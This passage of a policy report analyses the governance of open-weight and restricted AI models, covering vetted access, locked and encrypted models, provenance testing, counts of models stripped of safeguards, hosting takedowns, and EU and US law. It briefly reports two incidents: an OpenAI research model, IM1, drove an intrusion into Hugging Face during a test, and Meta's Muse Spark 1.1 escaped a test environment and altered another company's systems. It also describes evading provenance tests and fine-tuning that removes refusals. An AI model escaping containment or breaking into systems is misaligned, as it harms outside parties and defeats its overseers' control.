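Anthropic checks applicants' identities and security, and the requirements rise with each tier. A Korean summary of the rules, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Defense Access users also have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the secret codes that let software connect to a model. Anyone who steals or borrows a key can use the model as the approved customer, so this rule helps Anthropic know who is using it.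 LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

Anthropic has kept the June division between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos for its newest model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026). Organisations now apply for Mythos through either the cybersecurity programme or a similar one for life scientists.

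Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable, the public version, scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. It attributes the small difference to Fable's safeguards. Offering the public version with these safeguards and Mythos without them works only while Anthropic hosts both.

Monitoring varies even among approved users. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. But some customers in the cybersecurity programme already had agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, and they can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2 until a new system can monitor data stored on the customers' own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic knows who these customers are and can cut off their access, but it has less evidence for investigating misuse.

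A provider can also offer a model's help without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that lets business customers use Mythos to scan their code for flaws and suggest patches. This meets a common need while leaving less room for other uses than a general chat service would.

Nearly all the evidence on these programmes comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting them as useful. In October, when it announced a further effort to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. It added that those who protect critical infrastructure and open-source software are severely short of resources. Vetted access gives defenders a head start, but they benefit only if they have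 the staff to repair what they find.

### Split, locked and encrypted models

Vetted partners still have to send their data to a provider. Three technical approaches would let users run some or all of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps toward a full release.

The first form of access is the split model, in which some layers run on the user's device and the rest run on the developer's server. Neither side can produce an answer alone, so the developer can cut off a user by refusing to run its layers.

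The two sides have to communicate for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 2,000-token answer would take an extra 100 seconds. A hosted model avoids this delay because the server generates the whole answer itself.

Split models are also vulnerable to attackers, who can try to reconstruct the hidden layers or train replacements that behave the same way. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Researchers do not understand well how much harder this becomes with larger models or more hidden layers. Hiding more layers should help, but it also moves more of the computation back to the server, until the arrangement is little different from a hosted service. Most research on splitting has had other goals, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' inputs private from the developer.

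The second approach locks a model to particular hardware. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain secure chips hold the key, and copies on other machines would not run. A hospital could run the model on its own machines but could not pass on a working copy. The developer would know which customers had the chips, but it would not see what they asked the model unless the system also sent that information back.

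Hardware locking requires specialised chips, which many users don't have and smaller developers may not be able to afford to support. Open-weight models and the machines people run them on change constantly, which makes a common system hard to build. The lock must also work every time, because one customer who extracted and published the unencrypted weights would end the developer's control.

The third approach uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The basic RSA cipher gives a simple example. It encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power e and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number N. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their product:

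aᵉ × bᵉ = (ab)ᵉ (mod N)

A language model needs addition as well as multiplication, and newer encryption schemes support both. In the version Casper and colleagues describe, the developer publishes an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Users run the model themselves but must first send each request to the developer, which can record or refuse it.

Current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many. Casper and colleagues expect encryption and hardware locking to be useful in niche applications at best.

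All three approaches give up some of what makes open weights attractive. Split and encrypted models need a connection to the developer, and a locked model runs only on approved machines. Researchers could not freely examine or retrain the parts the developer hides. A developer that wants control today can get most of it more cheaply by hosting the model, unless its customers cannot let their data leave their own systems.

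### Favouritism, leaks and rivals

Vetted access lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". This omits the 40 or more other organisations that had access from the start, but most of the named partners were very large companies. Some of them compete with smaller firms that had to wait for Mythos, which could make those firms' products safer. Solaiman warns that restricted access further concentrates power by leaving important decisions with the developer.

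Solaiman and colleagues note that a developer that grants research access to experts in its own priority areas may exclude someone with an unexpected contribution. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals, which partly answers this objection. But a small hospital may not know it needs access until someone attacks it, and approval may then come too late. Clear criteria, a quick emergency procedure and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would make the system fairer.

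Leaks are a greater danger when partners receive the weights. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient of a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 recipients and about 87% with 200. Anthropic's Glasswing programme grew from roughly 50 organisations to 200, but its members use Mythos on servers they don't control. If a member shares a login, Anthropic can close the account, whereas leaked weights cannot be recovered.

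A leak can also end a planned hosted stage early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service launched. A developer that plans to improve its safeguards during a hosted stage therefore has to protect the weights as carefully as if it never meant to publish them.

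Staged release may also achieve little if a rival publishes a similar model first. Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open only as its developer demonstrates that it is safe, but they acknowledge that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

The earlier example can include this possibility. Let r be the probability that a rival immediately publishes a model that would cause the same harm anyway. Withholding one's own model then prevents the harm only if the rival does not publish, so the advantage of staging over immediate release is:

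−15 + d × (50 × (1 − r) − 10.5)

If r is 0.5, this is negative even when d is 1. On these numbers, a developer should not stage its release if it thinks a rival is at least 50% likely to make an equally dangerous one.

But this calculation counts the harm from the rival's release and leaves out the benefit. If the rival's model would do the same harm, it would probably also provide much of the same benefit, so the public would lose little by waiting for the second model. If it provided all of the benefit, staging would make no difference whenever the rival published, and the original calculation would apply whenever it did not, so the required d would still be 0.38.

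A company may skip a hosted period that would be worthwhile for everyone else, because it loses customers to a rival that publishes its weights first, even if the public loses nothing.

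## Tracing released models and acting through hosts and cloud providers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people compress, retrain and combine them. By August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, and users were adding about 200 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. If police investigating an attack on a hospital find one of these derivatives on a seized laptop, they will want to know which model it came from, how someone changed it, and who used it and for what.

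A model's weights contain evidence of its origin and later changes, which researchers call its provenance. Answering questions does not change the weights, so evidence of how the model was used has to come from logs, if anyone kept them.

### Watermarks

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by marking it before release. Some watermarks are added as the model writes. The program that picks each token favours certain choices, which leaves a pattern that a detector can find later. Anyone running a downloaded copy can replace that program, so a lasting mark has to be in the weights. The developer might train the model to respond oddly to an unusual prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights that a statistical test can detect.

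A developer could also mark each copy of a model's weights differently. If it gave copies to 50 vetted partners and one of them leaked its copy, the mark would show which partner it came from.

Watermarks have to survive changes to the model, though. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes, including fine-tuning, merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision, made watermarks undetectable. Distillation can defeat even the more durable marks because it produces a model with new weights. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting, which offenders can evade with some effort but which still helps investigators. It expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting sites to build the checks into their systems.

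### Testing whether two models are related

Most models carry no deliberate mark, but training leaves traces that serve a similar purpose. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. Their order doesn't affect the model's answers. If two developers train models from different random starting weights, the 17th unit in one has no particular relation to the 17th in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order.

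Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to test whether two models share an origin:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
3. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Combine the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would agree at least this well by chance.

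The test covered 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2, its ancestor. Comparing the models' outputs directly was less reliable. By that measure, two independently trained models looked more like Llama 2 than a model fine-tuned from it did.

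Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a version that still works after shuffling. In many language models, a layer calculates two values for each unit and multiplies them together. Anyone who shuffles one set of values has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The new version therefore pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set of values, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree when the models are related.

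The researchers tried to defeat this version of the test by replacing one layer of a Llama 2 derivative and retraining that layer from scratch. They did this separately for each of the model's 32 layers, and the test identified the derivative every time. It also works on models of different sizes, and showed which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one. Its result is not an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

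Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the model whose outputs it learned from, because its weights started from different random numbers. Their test therefore could not settle the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, even if Anthropic handed over Fable's weights.

Sometimes investigators can send a model questions but cannot download it, for example because a company sells access to it without saying where it came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. The tester sends T short random prompts to the suspect model and to its possible parent, and records how often both give the same next token:

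μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) ÷ T

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree too. So the tester also compares the suspect with several unrelated models, and concludes that it descends from the possible parent only if μ is significantly higher for that parent than for any of them.

In two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights. The test is not designed to withstand someone who deliberately changes a model's outputs to escape it. If a hosting site used it to screen millions of models, a larger share of the relationships it reported would be false, because very few of the models would descend from any one parent.

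A developer can also use its own training data as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of whether someone built a model, or generated a text, independently of the developer's model. According to the paper, developers may not want to show outsiders their training data, and the tests need either a lot of the suspect's output or the retraining of several models.

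### Rebuilding family trees

An investigator who knows that two models are related still has to work out which came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found two regularities that help. In a family tree of 21 models, the difference between two models' weights rose with the number of steps between them, with a correlation of 0.99. The number of extreme values among a model's weights tends to rise during general training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. So if one of two related models is a fine-tuned version of the other, the one with more extreme values is probably the parent.

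The algorithm measures the distance between every pair of models and uses the extreme values to infer the direction of descent. It then selects the tree that best fits both. It needs to be told whether each model came from general or specialised training, and it gives each model only one parent, so it cannot represent a merger of two models. Even a correct tree does not show what a change did, so an investigator has to test a model's behaviour to find out whether someone removed its refusals.

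Applying this to a whole hosting site would take far too many comparisons. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). A repository is a page that holds one model's files. With N repositories, the number of pairs is:

N(N − 1) ÷ 2 = 2,960,000 × 2,959,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 trillion

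At one second per comparison, a single machine would need about 139,000 years. Keeping up with new models would be nearly as impractical. The site grew by about 2,500 repositories a day, and comparing each with all the existing ones would take about 86,000 machines running around the clock.

A site could instead compare each new model with, say, 1,000 well-known base models. That comes to 2.5 million comparisons a day, which 29 machines could handle at the same speed of one comparison per second. Large models would take longer, but a big company could still afford the work. These comparisons would identify most families but wouldn't show how the models within each family are related.

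Uploaders could save much of this effort by stating where their models came from, but most do not. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) found that uploaders had named a parent model for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face. The team used the links uploaders provided to map about 63,000 models, at a time when the site hosted more than 1.5 million.

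An honest developer could also publish a proof of training, a cryptographic record showing that it trained a model in a particular way. The record could show, for example, that the developer left out a certain dataset, without revealing the data it did use. Casper and colleagues report that producing such proofs for models with billions of weights currently takes too much computing to be practical. Someone who has stripped a model of its safeguards also has no reason to provide a proof, so this method cannot identify altered models.

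### How many altered models there are

Published counts of language models with their safeguards removed range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. The largest comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It cites two earlier counts, by Sokhansanj and by Lin and colleagues. Casper found about 7,000 with a simple search for two words that people use to label such models.

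| Count by | Published | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | 11,000 | Machine learning, starting from a small set of known examples |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models profiled from Hugging Face repositories |
| Casper | Late 2025 | About 7,000 | Search for two words |
| 10a Labs | September 2026 | 12,360 | Search for many terms, sorted by a language model |

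Much of the variation comes from what each count includes. The 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs study consist of 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 mergers and 178 datasets. The figure of 3,471 is the better measure of how many times people have removed a model's safeguards, while the total of 12,360 shows how many places a person could find the results.

The count also depends on when it was made, because people published an average of about 89 original altered models a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month after a new tool made the work easier. At those rates, there were roughly 1,960 originals by the end of October. Together with an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, they would have filled about 6,600 repositories, close to Casper's figure. The two other 2025 studies found more, perhaps because they used different methods or included models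 from before 2024.

These numbers are approximate because nobody at 10a Labs checked the language model's sorting by hand, and the study left out private collections and other hosting sites. Altered models make up less than 1% of what Hugging Face hosts, but someone who intends harm needs only one that works.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an altered model. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes. These findings show what programmers built the applications for, but not who ran them or whether anyone was harmed.

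Image models offer clearer evidence of misuse because uploaders often name the person they are targeting. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 variants tagged as depicting celebrities. People downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the targets were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

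### Which models need a data centre

The argument that developers cannot enforce safeguards on released weights assumes that nobody else can see how people use the copies either. Whether this is true depends largely on the size of the model. People often store weights at lower precision to save memory, at some cost in quality. A model with P weights, stored at b bits each, takes up:

M = P × b ÷ 8 bytes

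A model with 3 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 terabytes, so it needs at least 19 specialised AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 35 billion weights at the same precision takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | A laptop |
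| Mid-sized model | 35 billion | 17.5 gigabytes | One consumer graphics card |
| Larger gpt-oss | About 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte chip |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 gigabytes | 7 such chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 such chips |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Few individuals own 18 such chips. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 therefore have to rent them from a cloud provider, or pay an inference service that runs the model for many customers. Either company can refuse to serve a customer. But a person can run an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop without anyone else knowing. In the 10a Labs study, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

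There is no sharp boundary between models that people can run at home and models that need a cloud provider. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that free software for running compressed models now supports versions with up to about 2.8 trillion weights. This software can use a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than specialised chips but much slower. Someone with an expensive workstation might therefore run a very large model at home. The slow speed would still be a serious obstacle to an attack that requires thousands of attempts.

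Providers' influence over large models will also matter less if small ones catch up. Once a 35-billion-weight model can do what now takes 3 trillion weights, an attacker will no longer need to rent computing hardware.

### What cloud and inference providers can see

An inference service receives every request and sends every answer, so it can run the same filters on an open-weight model as a developer runs on a model it hosts itself. A cloud provider that only rents out machines knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data they send, but it would have to inspect the rented machines to learn what customers ask a model. Customers such as hospitals and banks choose a cloud provider partly because it promises not to do that.

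Hosts and cloud providers can check who their customers are before serving them. The UK AI Security Institute lists these checks as a tool for managing open-weight models because they help a company monitor use and grant access selectively. The checks did not stop the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, which kept opening new accounts. A cloud provider might do better with customers who want many chips for weeks, because there are fewer of them and each spends enough to justify a close look.

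A customer turned away by one provider can go to another, and some providers do not want to enforce the original safeguards. According to 10a Labs, one inference service commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Customer checks will therefore leave gaps unless most providers apply similar rules, voluntarily or by law.

Monitoring also reduces the privacy of innocent customers. Suppose an inference service has a million customers, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Its filter flags 90% of the attackers and, by mistake, 0.1% of everyone else. Staff would have to read the conversations of 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Some of those conversations may concern illnesses, legal disputes or a company's security flaws. The service could reduce the harm by letting staff read only the flagged messages and deleting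 the rest quickly, but it would then have less evidence of attacks that unfold over many sessions.

Monitoring can drive people away from the providers that do it most carefully. A hospital, for example, may run a smaller model on its own machines instead, where no provider can detect misuse by its staff.

### Takedowns by hosting sites

Hosting sites can act on models of any size, because most people get even small models from them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) already called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when the site had about 300,000 model repositories, a tenth of what it has now.

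Civitai has blocked and removed harmful models, but its rules limit which ones it takes down. Hawkins and colleagues report that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making images of child sexual abuse, and that it was removing another five to ten models a month. They found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic images of children. But at the end of 2024, the site's rules did not clearly ban models of real adults made without their consent. The rules banned sexual images of real people on the site, but uploaders could still offer a model suited to making such images if they advertised it with innocent ones.

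Hugging Face had a stricter rule against publishing content without the consent of the people it showed. The researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there and concluded that the site probably acted mainly in response to complaints. Sites can enforce a rule only if they can recognise violations, and with thousands of uploads a day, nobody can test each model by hand.

Copies also make language models harder to remove from circulation. One account that had published 936 compressed copies of altered models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The study does not report whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. According to 10a Labs, the models remain available through copies held elsewhere.

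Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs argues that acting against a few such accounts would reduce supply more than acting against the many people who alter models. This is probably true in the short run, but these accounts rely largely on automated conversion, which others could take over, and people would keep the copies they already had.

A site could look for re-uploads by comparing file fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. This takes little computation and catches exact copies, but it fails if someone compresses or retrains the model, because any change to the file produces a different code. The relationship tests described above could find many of these changed versions. The site would then have to check each match, since a harmless medical model and one altered to remove its refusals may both derive from the same original.

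### Incident reports

When a model causes harm, investigators depend on the companies involved to report what they know. Hugging Face did so after the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and identify the affected credentials. OpenAI's models had broken in during an internal OpenAI test. The company published its own investigation on 26 August and identified an unreleased research model, IM1, as the main driver of the intrusion.

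Investigators could trace that attack to a particular model because both Hugging Face and the AI company had kept records. If someone had used a downloaded model on a private machine, Hugging Face would still have had its 17,000 entries, but no AI company would have had matching records.

Hugging Face also reported as a victim and knew of the harm directly, but a hosting site seldom learns what people do with the models they download. For released weights, reports are more likely to come from victims, the police, or inference services that notice a suspicious customer. These reports would be more useful if they named the model and any known parent model, so that hosts could look for related copies. Hosts would not need the customer's name to find the model, and including it could expose an innocent person.

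### Replacing a faulty version

A corrected version of a faulty model helps only if people switch to it, and download figures suggest they switch slowly. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026 came out that year, and that 13 dated from 2022. The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month when Hawkins and colleagues studied it, nearly three times as many as the newer and better Flux.

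Those users had received no safety warning, so they might switch faster if they were told of a serious fault. But many people use copies that the developer does not control. Of 28,531 repositories offering Qwen models in one popular compressed format, Alibaba had published only 54. It could correct those immediately, but for the rest it would have to persuade thousands of other uploaders to convert the new version, or ask Hugging Face to find and remove the old ones.

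## Legal responsibility before and after release

A legal duty works only if a regulator can find the party that owes it and can pressure that party to comply, such as through fines, loss of market access or arrest. After a release, there are four kinds of party to consider.

| Party | What the law can demand | Can a regulator find it? | Can a regulator reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests, documentation, safer training, or no release at all | Almost always, because its name is on the release | Yes at home; abroad, only through its sales, staff or partners |
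| Modifier | Documentation of the change, or a ban on publishing stripped models | Sometimes, though many use pseudonyms | Only if identified and within the jurisdiction |
| Intermediary | Customer checks, filters and removal of models | Yes | Usually, since the largest are big companies with offices in many countries |
| User | Obedience to the criminal law | Often only after the harm | If police can trace the attack to someone they can arrest |

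The developer is the easiest party to find, but legal duties on developers are most effective before the weights are public. Most rules in force or under discussion in late 2026 apply to developers, and several are less strict for models whose weights anyone can download.

### What the European Union asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires every such provider to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

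Open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this narrowly, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or set extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million.

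The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, so the most capable open-weight models are subject to much the same rules as hosted ones.

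The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document from July 2025, describes how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it treats misuse as hard to monitor after an open release and emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model. Its safety chapter calls for protections that withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, taking account of how the developer plans to distribute the model. This comes close to requiring a tampering evaluation, but the Code sets no tampering budget, so two developers could test against very different attackers and both say they had followed it.

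Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work on a hosted service, but for published weights it could only stop further official downloads.

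The EU's AI Act is easier to enforce against some developers than others. Mistral is French and signed the code of practice. Meta refused to sign, but the Commission could collect a fine from its large European revenues. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developer, and a company that gives its weights away may earn little in Europe. Some developers have tried to avoid the rules by excluding Europeans in their licences, as Meta did with Llama 4. In that case, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe as the model's provider. The Commission can then enforce the rules against that company, though the company did not train the model and may know little about how its safeguards work.

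### When a modifier becomes a provider

A person who changes a model might also owe duties under the Act. The Commission did not want every business that adapts a model to become a regulated provider, so its guidelines set a threshold. If C₀ is the computing that went into training the original model and Cₘ the computing used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when:

Cₘ > C₀ ÷ 3

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Retraining all of a model's weights doesn't change how many there are, so the two amounts of compute can be compared by tokens alone. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the threshold of one third is about 183 billion. The longest attack in that study used 305 million tokens, which is 0.055% of the original training and about 1/600 of the threshold.

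Removing a model's refusals takes far less training than the threshold. In one study, fine-tuning undid safety training within dozens of steps. At that study's rate, 100 steps would use about 3 million tokens, which is 1/60,000 of the threshold.

Often a modifier does not know how much computing the original took. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then use a third of 10²⁵ operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so retraining all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on the same 305 million tokens would take at most:

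6 × 2.8 × 10¹² × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ operations

That is still 650 times too little. It is also an overestimate if K3, like many large models, uses only some of its weights for each token.

Modifications that exceed the guideline's threshold tend to be expensive and made for legitimate purposes. Zhu and colleagues tested methods of tracing models on several Llama 2 derivatives, one of which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, about 37% as many as Llama 2 itself. A company that did this today and offered the result in Europe would become a provider even if the model were harmless, while someone who used a rented chip to remove a model's refusals and then uploaded it would not. The guideline measures effort, which is a reasonable indicator of who can afford to write documentation but a very poor indicator of who has made a model more dangerous.

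The Commission could add a second test based on what a modifier did, making anyone who knowingly publishes a model without its safeguards legally responsible for it, however little compute the modification used. The rule would need an exception for researchers, who publish altered models so that others can check their work. It would also have to account for accidents, since fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals too. Most of the people it covered would have pseudonymous accounts, so in practice a hosting site would have to identify them or remove their models.

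Until then, someone who modifies a model but stays below the threshold may still have duties under other parts of the Act, for example if they sell a medical product built on it. Uploading the altered weights does not by itself give them the duties of a model provider.

### The American review and its exclusion of open models

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Instead, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials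 to choose those partners. The order also promises to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access.

The exclusion of open-weight models comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order, not from the order's text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source. The framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. According to sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), officials might include open models later.

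Outsiders cannot check the framework's wording because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that there was still no public answer as to which models it covers. Some open-weight companies don't know whether they could submit a model, according to Fortune (2026). They worry that customers will prefer closed models that look as if the government has approved them.

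For closed models, government review may not be voluntary in practice. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence to publish a model, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers face this threat in every later review. It cites OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. The think tank wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law that would make any restriction on a model, open or closed, public and subject to challenge in court.

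If that account is right, a developer can avoid a review that has real force by publishing its model's weights. MacCarthy (2026) gives Meta as an example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta's hosted model, Muse Spark 1.1, got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from testing just because more people will be able to run it. A release cannot be undone, so the review is the last chance to stop it, which is a reason to review open models more carefully than hosted ones.

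The order has one provision that applies to open weights without special wording. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. A criminal who uses a downloaded model commits the same crime as one who uses a hosted model, though prosecutors would have fewer records to work with.

### The September accord and state laws

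On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
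2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

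Of the six signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have published open-weight models, and Anthropic has not. An auditor could ask whether a company tampered with a model before releasing it, which would be valuable if the January standards call for it. After release, a company's promise to monitor deployment can cover only its own service. Amazon, Thinking Machines, Mistral and all Chinese developers are outside the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has urged the government's task force to take up the security of open-weight models. It also reports that the task force may let industry set up a body to regulate itself. Large customers could make membership a condition of doing business, but a company with no American customers would have little reason to join.

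State laws have more force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

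Neither law exempts open-weight models or requires a minimum level of tamper resistance. In California, a developer could publish a plan admitting that a skilled attacker could undo the model's safeguards, and still release the weights. The laws do make it harder for developers to stay silent about the problem. Their incident-reporting rules will work less well for downloaded models, because developers can't report attacks they don't know about.

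These laws may not last. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado AI law, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily suspend some state rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### How export law treats published weights

American export law restricts sending sensitive technology abroad, but it generally does not apply to technology already "published", meaning available to the public without limits on passing it on. This exemption is sensible for a physics textbook, but it also means that publishing a model's weights can remove them from export controls, even though that might be the release a government most wants to stop.

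In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced the first export controls on model weights. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the controls exempted open-weight models. They also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release therefore freed some closed models from control too, much as each release moves the baseline in a marginal-risk test.

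The rule controlled a closed model derived from an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The training needed to strip safeguards would have fallen even further below this threshold than it falls below Europe's.

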